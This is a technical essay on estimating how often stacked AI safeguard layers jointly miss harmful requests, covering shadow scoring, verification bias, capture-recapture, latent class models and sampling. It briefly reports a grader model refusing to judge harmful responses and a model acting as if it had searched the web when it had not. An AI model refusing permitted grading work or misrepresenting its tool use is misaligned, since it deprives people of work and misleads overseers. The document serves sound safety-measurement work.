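A developer may request one model version and get an answer from another. In his October 2026 study, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of his judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. The transcripts showed a refusal before the switch in 12 of these batches and a change of version without a refusal in two. In the other 36, the switch showed only in the field that recorded the served model on every call.

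The switch was also related to the judge's input. Opus 4.8 handled 79% of the harmful cases in one of Yang's three test sets, 50% in another and 32% in the third, so differences between the test sets could partly reflect differences between the models. Yang had decided in advance to base the main analysis on whichever version answered most batches, because he expected switches to be rare. That would have left 279 of 560 harmful cases, so he kept all the batches and also reported the two versions separately.

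Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. Anthropic's fallback feature can switch models after a refusal, and it can send later turns to the fallback model with no new refusal to mark the change. Anthropic leaves automatic model switching on by default in its own products, including its coding tool Claude Code. Evaluation software has begun to record such switches. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's testing framework, records which model served each response.

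Differences between model versions can be large. With referrals counted as stops, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's 560 harmful cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later collection that fixed the version on every call. An older set of verdicts, also recorded as Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses, but the two sets used different prompts and batch sizes, so a version number alone doesn't identify the layer. When Yang had three judges repeat about 100 cases each, with one case per call instead of ten, 10% to 16% of their verdicts changed. A developer who runs shadow scoring in cheap overnight batches could therefore get verdicts that the live layer would not have given.

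Bhowmik corrected an error of this kind. In an earlier version of his study, he ran one defence on a different model from its baseline and measured a 4.4-percentage-point loss in accuracy. The change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points.

### When a layer asks for human review

One of Yang's four judges, recorded as GPT-5.5, answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful cases, referring them to a person. The other layers each did this on 2 to 17 cases. If referrals count as stops, this judge missed 8 cases (1.4%) and was the most accurate of the four. Counting referrals as misses raises its total to 55 (9.8%), and it no longer stands out.

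The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, including one about how strongly this judge's misses appeared to correlate with the others'. Counting referrals as stops made the judge look better each time. For example, when he added this judge to the other three, it seemed to catch 21 harmful cases that all three had missed, but 8 of those were referrals.

Whether a referral counts as a stop or a miss depends on the deployment. It is a stop if the system waits for a reviewer and the reviewer rejects the action. It is a miss if the action goes ahead before anyone looks. The record should therefore keep "review" as a separate verdict, along with the reviewer's decision and whether the system waited for it. The developer can then count each referral by its actual result instead of by assumption.

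### What shadow scoring can't recover

When a layer blocks a prompt before the main model responds, the developer doesn't know whether the model would have refused or whether the output classifier would have flagged its answer. The developer can have the model respond in isolation and run the classifier on its answer without delivering it to the user. This means deliberately producing harmful material, which then needs secure storage. It also yields only one of many possible responses, since a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Even one complete attempt is hard to obtain for an agent, because its second command may depend on the result of the first, and the developer can safely run the first only in a simulated system.

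A layer that stops a response during generation leaves only part of it for the other layers to check. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* check the text as the model writes it. If one of them stops the response after 200 words, another that would have recognised the harm at word 300 will appear to have missed it. Outside developers may not even see the partial response. If Anthropic's API falls back to another model partway through an answer, and the request doesn't use streaming (which delivers text as the model produces it), the response omits what the original model wrote.

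Some layers can't be scored from saved text alone. Running a new probe on an old exchange requires the main model's activations, which the developer must either have stored or regenerate with the same version of the model. The effect of the model's own refusal training is even harder to isolate, because the developer can't remove that training without changing the model in other ways.

If A alters the prompt, B may give different verdicts on the altered text and the original. Both are valid, but the first shows how B performs after A, and the second shows how it would perform without A.

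In a system with memory, one intervention can affect later behaviour. The agents in Bhowmik's experiment stored facts from a conversation and retrieved them to answer questions. One defence blocked 9 of 2,250 messages, the same three in each of three repeated runs. Answer accuracy rose by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik did not credit the defence, because blocking a message changes which memories the agent extracts later. Accuracy on one conversation also moved by 9 points under a defence that never blocked anything, so ordinary variation between runs is large.

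Shadow verdicts are therefore easiest to interpret up to the first point where a layer would have changed the conversation. After that, the recorded messages no longer show what would have happened with the alternative stack. The developer can run the conversation with each stack in a test environment, but a simulated user has to replace the real one, who might have rephrased the request or given up.

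### Cost, delay and retention

Sampling keeps the amount of compute manageable. In the earlier cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the small classifier used about 77% of the compute because it scored all traffic, while the larger one scored about 10% of it. By these figures, running the larger classifier on all traffic would roughly triple the total compute, but running it on a random 1% would add only about 2%. In the later system, the probe uses almost no compute, so scoring all traffic with the larger classifier would multiply the total by about 18, and scoring a random 1% would add about a sixth.

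Shadow scoring needn't delay users, since it can run after they have received their response. It needs its own computing capacity, because shadow calls that compete with live ones may cause the timeouts that let requests through unfiltered.

Privacy is a tighter constraint, because grading a request requires its text, and linking attempts requires keeping that text for a while. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a policy, in effect since June 2026, of keeping prompts and outputs from the company's most capable models for 30 days. The company does this because some attacks only show up across many requests, such as sending hundreds of variations of a prompt until one works. Its staff can't read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something. A developer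 with similar rules may need an automated grader for the random sample, since most of the sample won't have a flag that would justify human review.

Deletion rules can also skew the records. Under the consumer policy in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as of July 2026, the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. When a user deletes a conversation, the company removes it from storage within 30 days, unless it was flagged or another exception applies. A year later, the flagged requests may still be available while some of the unflagged ones are gone, possibly including requests that every layer missed. The developer therefore has to draw and grade the random sample before deletion.

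Some business customers don't want the developer to hold their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, announced a system that lets customers keep monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer, with no need for review by Anthropic's staff. The people best placed to label a request therefore work for the customer, and the developer would need their labels to calculate a miss rate.

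OpenAI is testing a different system, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal while preserving its commitment not to retain customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). To measure joint failures under such a limit, a developer would have to run the shadow layers and the grader before the text is deleted, and keep only their scores and the sampling probabilities. The developer could still change a threshold later, but couldn't run a new classifier on the old requests or correct a wrong label.

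## Finding the harmful requests that no layer flagged

Shadow scoring records the verdict each layer would have given on a request, but not whether the request was harmful. A reviewer can judge that when at least one layer flags the request. No flag prompts a review of the requests that every layer passed, so the developer needs another way to find the joint misses, which are the harmful requests among them.

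People who judge a search by what it found tend to think it went well. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron. Lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant material, but on average they had found only 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which probably helped convince them that they had found most of the relevant material.

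### Checking only what was flagged

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Because the definitive examination is invasive, doctors mostly reserve it for patients with abnormal screening results. The patients whom the screening test wrongly cleared stay out of the data, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them.

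Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with invented numbers. Of 500 people screened for cancer, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction scales the cancers found in each group up to the whole group. The 5 cancers among people with normal scans become 50, and the 50 among people with abnormal scans become about 67. The scan therefore catches about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, which makes its miss rate 43% instead of 9%.

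With two layers, the bias also distorts the apparent correlation between their misses. In the running example, each layer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 50 of those requests get past both. Reviewers who check everything that at least one layer flagged will find 950 harmful requests. Each layer missed 50 of those, so its miss rate appears to be 5.3% instead of 10%. The reviewed set excludes every request that both layers missed, so the joint miss rate appears to be zero instead of 5%, and phi appears to be −0.06 instead of 0.44. The developer would wrongly conclude that each layer catches everything the other misses.

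*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests, and the same method applies to safeguards with little change. Reviewers label a random sample from each combination of verdicts (both layers flagged, only A, only B, or neither), and the developer weights the results as in shadow scoring. The estimated number of harmful requests in the last group is the estimate of joint misses.

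The correction assumes that only the verdicts influenced which requests the reviewers saw. If they picked unflagged requests from accounts they already suspected, the estimated harmful share would be too high. The correction is also unreliable when reviewers find few or no misses. In the cancer example, finding one false negative instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the patients it examined was a false negative. One false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%. How many requests a developer has to sample to avoid this problem needs separate treatment.

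### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers routinely run a version of this check. When one side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents, it usually runs search terms over a collection and reviews the hits. In an *elusion test*, it then reviews a random sample of the null set, the documents it left out. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate.

Favro ruled on an elusion test in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, a July 2023 order in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius had produced 54 emails and then sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,000. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro multiplied this rate by the size of the null set, which had grown to about 660,000, and estimated that roughly 530 relevant documents remained. That is about ten times the 54 emails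 the test was meant to check, although Deal Genius had produced other documents separately.

An elusion rate can therefore be low even when a review has missed most of the relevant material. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a review that marks every document irrelevant. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the review's elusion rate is 1%. Likewise, if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a stack that never blocks anything has an elusion rate of only 0.01%, although it lets through every harmful request. The stack in the running example lets through 5% of harmful requests, so on a day with 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, its elusion rate is about 0.0005%. The elusion rate is informative only after the developer converts it into a number of missed harmful requests and compares that with the number the stack stopped.

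A further search in the Deal Genius case found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the random sample. A sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of the 28, so Favro's reason for doubting the test is weak. But the search shows that someone who knows what to look for can find things that random sampling almost never will. Grossman and Cormack recommend such targeted searches when relevant documents are rare, and compare them to audit sampling in accounting. A developer could similarly search unflagged traffic for the wording of a newly discovered attack. Any harmful request found this way is a real miss and may reveal a whole category of misses, but the count is only a minimum, because nobody knows what share of the misses the search could have found.

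### Estimating the unseen from overlap

Because labels are expensive, evaluators may want to infer the number of joint misses from how the layers' catches overlap. Biologists use a similar method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

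Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive, and layers A and B each catch 800, including 720 that both catch. Together they catch 880 and miss 120. Someone who knew only what the layers caught could estimate the total from the overlap. B caught 720 of A's 800, or 90%. If B caught the same share of all harmful requests, its 800 catches would be 90% of the total, so the total would be about 889 and the estimated number missed by both layers would be about 9.

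The error comes from assuming independence. B caught 90% of what A caught, but only 80 of the 200 requests that A missed, or 40%. Let $s$ be the number of requests both layers stop, $u$ the number only A misses, and $v$ the number only B misses. Capture-recapture estimates the number $m$ that both miss as

$$\hat m = \frac{uv}{s} = \frac{80 \times 80}{720} \approx 9$$

The odds ratio for the two layers is $ms/(uv)$, so the estimate equals the true number divided by the odds ratio, which is 13.5 here. A developer who knew the odds ratio could correct the estimate exactly, but calculating it requires $m$, the number being estimated. The three counts in the log are equally consistent with 0, 9, 120 or 5,000 joint misses.

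Fish have the same problem, since warier fish avoid both nets. With three catches, biologists can allow each pair of catches to be related, provided they assume that the relationship is the same for fish in the third catch as for the rest. That assumption isn't safe for safeguards either. The invented layers from earlier each miss 2% of easy requests and 82% of hard ones, and a tenth of harmful requests are hard. Three such layers let through about 55 of 1,000 harmful requests. Capture-recapture applied to their catches estimates 0.1 joint misses if it assumes independence, and about 207 if it allows for related pairs. The second model exactly reproduces the number of requests in every observed combination of catches, so checking it against the log would not reveal that its estimate is nearly four times the true number.

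### Latent class models

Capture-recapture also requires every flagged request to be harmful. *Latent class models* drop this requirement by treating each request's true status as unknown. Fitting one means finding the combination of miss rates, false-alarm rates and prevalence (the harmful share of traffic) that best explains the pattern of flags.

Hui and Walter introduced the version that medical and veterinary researchers use when no definitive test exists. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its three assumptions: prevalence differs between the populations, each test is equally accurate in all of them, and the tests are independent once the true status is fixed. For two layers that catch shares $c_A$ and $c_B$ of harmful requests and falsely flag shares $f_A$ and $f_B$ of harmless ones, the chance that both flag a request from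 population $i$, where a share $\pi_i$ is harmful, is

$$\Pr(\text{both flag}) = c_A c_B\,\pi_i + f_A f_B\,(1-\pi_i)$$

Similar equations cover the other three patterns. Since the four patterns add up to 100%, one population gives three independent numbers, too few to solve for five unknowns (two catch rates, two false-alarm rates and the prevalence). A second population adds three numbers and only one unknown, its own prevalence, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns. That is enough to solve the model, but not to also estimate dependence between the layers.

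Adding more populations doesn't help if there are only two layers. Suppose neither layer ever raises a false alarm, and both miss 120 of every 1,000 harmful requests, as in the capture-recapture example. If those 120 requests were instead harmless and the layers never missed anything together, every flag in every population would stay the same, however common harmful requests are there. The developer therefore can't tell from the data whether the joint pass-through rate is 12% or zero. If the developer fits the model assuming independence, the estimate is again 9 joint misses per 1,000. The assumption of equal accuracy across populations is also doubtful for real traffic, because a population with more attackers probably has harder requests as well as more harmful ones.

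With three layers, a single population provides enough data for the estimate, if the layers are still assumed to be independent. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* used three typhoid tests this way and justified the assumption on the grounds that the tests react to different antibodies or antigens. But all three tests might have less to detect in a mild infection, just as a harmful request that is hard to recognize can get past unrelated layers.

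Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, measured the errors caused by wrongly assuming independence. They simulated four tests, two of which gave correlated results among diseased patients, under 504 combinations of conditions with 1,000 data sets each. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of the correlated tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by almost 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of cases. It also underestimated how common the disease was. Both errors would be expected if the model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. When two safeguard layers often miss the same requests, their agreement leads the model to classify those requests as harmless.

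The usual checks for dependence identified the correlated pair in only 10% to 12% of the simulations. In 50% to 65%, they instead identified the other two tests, which were independent. A developer who relied on such a check could replace the wrong layer.

More elaborate models allow for dependence, but the developer has to choose its form. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of methods for diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are usually very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. It suggests applying a definitive test to part of the sample. For safeguards, this means labelling some requests, including some that no layer flagged. Latent class models can extract more information from a limited set of labels, but they can't replace the labels.

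### False findings swamp real ones

Labelling errors matter much more for unflagged traffic than for flagged traffic. Suppose one unflagged request in a million is harmful, and the developer has a language model grade a million of them. If the grader wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful, it returns about 1,000 false findings for each true one.

Joint misses are more common in the running example, at about one unflagged request in 200,000, but the result is still useless. If the grader labelled all 10 million requests and made no other errors, it would mark about 10,000 harmless requests as joint misses, along with the 50 real ones. The joint pass-through rate would appear to be 91% instead of 5%. Subtracting the expected number of false findings would help only if the developer knew the grader's false-positive rate more precisely than any developer is likely to. If the rate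 were 0.101% instead of an assumed 0.100%, the subtraction would leave 100 false findings, twice the number of real misses.

The practical alternative is for people to check every request the grader marks. In a random sample of a million unflagged requests, they would check about 1,000 requests to find 5 real misses. But a reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of the grader's false findings would add about 10 false misses to the count. Having a second reviewer check each confirmed case would remove most of these errors, unless the two reviewers tend to misjudge the same requests.

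### When the grader shares the layers' blind spots

Human checks don't recover harmful requests that the grader passed. This doesn't change the estimated joint failure rate if the grader misses the same share of the requests that got past every layer as of those that were stopped. For example, if 50 of 1,000 harmful requests got past every layer, the true rate is 5%. A grader that finds 90% of each group would find 45 of those 50 and 855 of the 950 stopped requests, and 45 out of 900 is still 5%.

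A grader built on the same kind of model as the layers will probably overlook a larger share of the joint misses than of the stopped requests, because the requests that got past the layers are the ones that are hard for such models to recognise. If the grader still finds 90% of the stopped requests but only 40% of the joint misses, it will find 855 stopped requests and 20 joint misses, and the estimated joint rate falls to 2.3%. A shared blind spot therefore makes the stack look safer than it is. For example, two of Yang's judges each missed 10.5% of 560 harmful actions, and 29 of those misses were the same. If one judge were the layer and the other the grader, the grader would overlook about half of the layer's misses, and the layer's miss rate would appear to be 6% instead of 10.5%.

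The grader may also wrongly flag some of the harmless requests that the layers block. A stack that wrongly blocks 0.05% of 10 million requests blocks 5,000 harmless ones. If the grader labels a fifth of those harmful, the developer will count 1,000 harmless requests as harmful ones that were stopped. That alone would halve the estimated joint failure rate, to about 2.5%.

Unchecked false findings raise the estimate and shared blind spots lower it, so the two errors could cancel and produce a plausible figure by coincidence. Having people check the grader's findings removes most of the upward error but leaves the downward error, so the resulting estimate is best read as a minimum.

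### How reliable one grader was

Alotaibi and Ahmed were unusually thorough in checking their grader, a language model that scored responses against a rubric to decide whether an attack had succeeded (a "breach"). They set its temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable, and compared 6,474 pairs of calls with identical prompts. The rubric score still differed in 17.6% of pairs and the breach label in 4.7%. Two layers that let through exactly the same response could therefore receive different labels. To prevent this, they judged each distinct response five times and applied the majority label wherever the same text appeared.

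The grader gave no judgement on 240 of 8,003 responses because it refused to engage with the material. These refusals were concentrated where attacks had succeeded. A second grader from a different developer judged all 240 and classed 167 as breaches. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted these ungraded responses as harmless, they would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the layers. This is verification bias at the grading stage, because more harmful responses are less likely to get a label.

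Alotaibi and Ahmed also had a person label 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdict. The annotator found 494 breaches, whereas the automated labels gave 402. Judged against the human labels, automated grading found 69% of the breaches, and 85% of the breaches it reported were real. These percentages come from deliberately difficult cases. The grader's five judgements had disagreed on 341 of the 618 responses, and another 197 were refusals. When the human labels were substituted in the main data, attack success rose by no more than 6 points for any layer. The human labels are themselves somewhat uncertain, because the only annotator was one of the two authors, though the annotator gave the same answer on 93% of 124 responses labelled a second time. The annotator also disagreed with the grader on 17 of 80 randomly chosen responses where its five judgements had been unanimous. Repeating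 a grader's judgement reduces random variation, but it can't correct mistakes that the grader makes every time.

### A labelling protocol

A workable protocol starts by defining what counts as harmful. A request can be harmful even if the model's answer was useless, so the developer has to choose whether to label requests or responses and apply that choice to every group. Reviewers should also see the surrounding conversation, since a request for one step of an attack may look innocent on its own.

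To compare two methods of document review, Grossman and Cormack recommend drawing random samples from all four combinations of verdicts, including documents that neither method selected. They then shuffle the samples together and give them to an expert who doesn't know which group a document came from or what anyone decided about it earlier. They cite evidence that knowing these things affects how people label documents, regardless of their motivation. A reviewer who knows that every layer passed a request might be quicker to call it harmless.

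Unflagged traffic needs automated graders first, because people can't read enough of it. It makes sense to use several graders, built on different models from one another and from the layers. A request would then go to human review if any grader flags it or refuses to judge it. The reviewers should also receive a random sample of the requests that all the graders passed. Otherwise the results will still have verification bias, from the graders instead of the layers.

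Ideally, the same people would label flagged and unflagged requests by the same standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks better than it is when researchers check its positive results with a superior method and its negative results with a different one. A developer could run into this problem if privacy rules let staff read only flagged conversations. If people can't read the unflagged requests, the automated graders that label them should at least label the flagged ones too, so that the developer can measure how their labels differ from the human reviewers'.

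At least two people should independently label each request that may be a joint miss. Grossman and Cormack report that equally qualified reviewers disagree about the relevance of roughly 30% of documents, and judging harm may be no easier. The developer should keep the requests on which the labels differ. For one of the test sets that Yang used, an independent annotator relabelled 224 cases, and the 31 on which the labels differed were discarded. Discarding such cases gives cleaner labels, but ambiguous cases may also be the ones that several layers miss, so removing them could make the joint rate look lower. The developer can instead send them to a third reviewer and report the joint rate twice, counting any that remain doubtful first as harmless and then as harmful.

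Some labels will arrive months later, for example when an investigation into a cyberattack or fraud leads back to conversations that no layer flagged. Medical studies use follow-up in a similar way. The radiology review describes a lung scan study in which 74 patients with normal or nearly normal results did not have the definitive examination, so the researchers relied on whether signs of a blood clot appeared later. Investigations are a much less complete form of follow-up, because a harmful request may have no visible consequences, or none that anyone traces to the model. They may also start from accounts that some layer had flagged for something else. For both reasons, investigations alone can't establish the joint failure rate.

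Confirmed misses from investigations are more useful as a test of the graders. The developer can mix them into the review queue, disguised as ordinary traffic, and count how many are recognised. If the graders and reviewers find only 12 out of 20, they are probably also overlooking a substantial share of the joint misses in the random sample. Red-team requests that passed every layer can be used the same way and are easier to obtain. However, a grader that recognises elaborate attacks may still overlook a plainly worded request from an ordinary user.

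## Estimating rare joint failures in production traffic

Even with perfect labels, the developer has to decide how many unflagged requests to label and what to conclude if the sample contains one joint miss or none. Suppose 10 million requests pass every layer unflagged in one month, and 10 of them are harmful. The stack stops another 190 harmful requests that month, so the true joint pass-through rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. The developer knows about the 190 requests that were stopped but not the 10 that passed, and can label 300,000 of the unflagged requests.

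### Exact intervals and the rule of three

A simple random sample of 300,000 contains 0.3 joint misses on average, and about 74% of such samples contain none. Finding none doesn't show that the rate is zero, but it does rule out high rates. If each request has probability $p$ of being a joint miss, independently of the others, then $n$ requests contain none with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

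$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. In the example, the limit is 1 in 100,000, or 100 joint misses among the ten million requests, so the joint pass-through rate could be anywhere from zero to 34% (100 out of 290).

If the sample does contain joint misses, the *exact binomial interval* (or Clopper–Pearson interval) applies the same reasoning in both directions. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high would have only a 2.5% chance. For rare events, the relative width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many the sample contains:

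| Joint misses found | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The first row has 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for error at the top.

The developer in the example would have to label all ten million requests to find ten joint misses. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that the number of labels needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. They compared two versions of a model on a task where the insecure answer was rare. Two thousand responses from each version typically contained no failures, so the researchers couldn't tell whether extra training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand responses to show that it had.

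Even small counts can sometimes show that two layers don't miss independently. Yang's rule layer and one of his judges both missed 7 of 560 harmful actions, which gives an interval of about 0.5% to 2.6% for their joint miss rate. If their misses were independent, the expected rate would be the product of their miss rates, 1.4%, which is well inside the interval. For the two judges that shared 29 misses, the interval of 3.5% to 7.4% excludes the 1.1% expected under independence. In a test set with 129 harmful actions, the rule layer shared no misses with the judges. By the rule of three, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%, so Yang could give only a lower bound on the number of equivalent layers.

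Large platforms have the same problem. Meta estimates the share of Facebook and Instagram views that show content violating its rules, but for the rarest violations it gives only an upper bound. Its example is an upper bound of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, which by the rule of three would take about 7,500 sampled views with no violation. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model to estimate how often its models misbehave in production. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about twice in 200,000, and a count of two has an interval from 0.2 to 7.2.

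These intervals cover only sampling error. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the misbehaviour of new OpenAI models by having them respond to earlier conversations from real users. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. For one behaviour, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their test environment and the live service, which no sampling interval would cover.

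The intervals also assume that the developer fixed the sample size in advance. A developer who recalculates the upper limit every week and stops at the first reassuring value has many chances to stop too early. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the probability that the next output shows a kind of failure not seen before. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. Their method resembles a gambler repeatedly betting that this probability is below some value. While the probability is above that value, the odds don't favour the gambler, so a large profit is evidence that the probability has fallen below it. This limit suits a developer who fixes each kind of miss after finding it and mainly wants to know how often new kinds will turn up.

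### Spending labels where misses are likely

A developer can find more joint misses with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious requests more heavily and weighting the results as in shadow scoring. If request $i$ has a known, nonzero probability $\pi_i$ of selection, and $y_i$ is 1 for a joint miss and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of joint misses is

$$\hat M = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

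With correct labels, this is right on average. If the developer selects requests independently of one another, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat M) = \sum_{i \in \text{joint misses}} \frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}$$

The sum includes only the joint misses. A miss the developer was certain to select adds nothing to the variance, while one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection adds 999. A scorer therefore helps only to the extent that it gives high scores to the actual misses, and a few misses with very low scores can account for nearly all the variance.

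In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides requests into groups and samples each at its own rate. Meta does this for certain violations, sampling more heavily in parts of its services where violations are more likely. In score-weighted sampling, the probability varies from item to item. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Each item's weight is

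$$w = C\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C$ is the number of views, $s$ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the score affects selection. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection. The scores determine only what gets labelled and never serve as labels. Pinterest sets $\gamma$ to 1. In the authors' simulations, precision deteriorated sharply when $\gamma$ was much above 2, because a few items then carried very large weights.

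Dobi and colleagues monitor this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision. If sampled item $i$ counts for $a_i$ views, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum a_i\right)^2}{\sum a_i^2}$$

They also track how many violations the sample contains, which they call the binding quantity for rare policies. A sample can have a large effective size and still contain no violations.

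### Ten million requests with ten joint misses

Suppose the developer has a scorer that is separate from the stack, and 6 of the 10 joint misses are among the 10,000 requests it scores highest. The developer labels all 10,000 and finds the 6. The developer then uses the remaining 290,000 labels on a random sample of the other 9,990,000 requests, which contain the other 4 joint misses. The sample contains 0.12 of these 4 on average, and it contains none about 89% of the time.

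By the rule of three, a sample of 290,000 with no joint misses is still consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 290,000 among the other requests, or about 103 joint misses. The total is therefore between 6 and 109.

| | Simple sample | Targeted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses found on average | 0.3 | 6.1 |
| Most likely number found | 0 | 6 |
| Range for the total in that case | 0 to 100 | 6 to 109 |
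| Range for the joint pass-through rate | 0% to 34% | 3% to 36% |

The targeted sample contains about 20 times as many joint misses, each of which the developer can study and fix. It also raises the lower limit, but the upper limit hardly changes because it depends on the 9,990,000 low-scoring requests, and the developer has labelled only 3% of those.

A better scorer wouldn't change that. If it put 9 of the 10 joint misses in the top 10,000, the developer would find those 9, but even if a sample of the remaining requests contained no misses, there could still be up to about 103 more. To lower that limit to 10, the developer would have to label about 2.6 million of the remaining requests and find no misses. The developer could instead estimate how many misses the scorer overlooks, but this again requires misses found some other way.

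The weighted estimate is erratic, as in the shadow-scoring example. Each miss found in the second group counts as about 34, so the estimate is 6 in about 89% of samples and 40 in most of the others. It averages 10, as it should, with a standard deviation of about 12, compared with 18 for the simple sample. When the estimate is 6, the usual variance formula gives a standard error of zero, because the developer was certain to select all 6 misses found. A dashboard using that formula would show 6 joint misses with no uncertainty, so the developer needs to calculate an exact limit for the second group separately.

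Moving labels between the groups wouldn't help much. With rare events, the variance is lowest when each group's sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the fraction of its requests that are misses. That fraction is about 1,500 times higher in the top group, so its sampling rate should be about 39 times higher. The developer samples 3% of the other requests, and 39 times that is more than 100%, so the best allocation is to label the entire top group.

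### Correcting machine labels with human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses machine labels for all the data and human labels for a random part of it. It adds two averages:

$$\hat p = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{machine labels}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

Here $f$ is the machine label, $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of requests with only machine labels and $n$ is the number with both. If the machine marks too many requests, the correction is negative and removes the excess on average. Without the correction, the interval based on machine labels did not include the true value in any application in the original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

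How many human labels this saves depends on how closely the machine labels track the human ones. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, study a refined version that multiplies the machine labels by a factor λ, chosen to minimise the variance. When machine labels are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about $R^2$, the squared correlation between human and machine labels. For yes-or-no labels, their formulas give $R^2$ from the prevalence and the machine's error rates. When the event is very rare, these reduce to

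$$R^2 \approx \text{sensitivity} \times \text{precision}$$

Sensitivity is the share of real misses that the machine marks, and precision is the share of its marks that are real misses.

In the example, suppose the machine labels the scorer's top 10,000 requests "harmful". Its sensitivity is 60% and its precision is 6 in 10,000, so $R^2$ is 0.00036, and prediction-powered inference would save about 100 of the 300,000 human labels. To save half, the scorer would have to mark the 6 real misses and only about one harmless request in ten million. The original version, with λ fixed at 1, would need about a thousand times as many human labels as using human labels alone for the same variance, because nearly all its variance would come from false marks.

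The method works much better when harmful requests are common. If a tenth of requests were harmful, a scorer that had the same sensitivity and marked 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful would save more than half of the human labels. The method could therefore reduce the human labelling needed for flagged traffic, where the developer needs to know how many harmful requests the stack stopped. For unflagged traffic, the scorer is more useful for choosing which requests people label than for adjusting an estimate from a simple sample.

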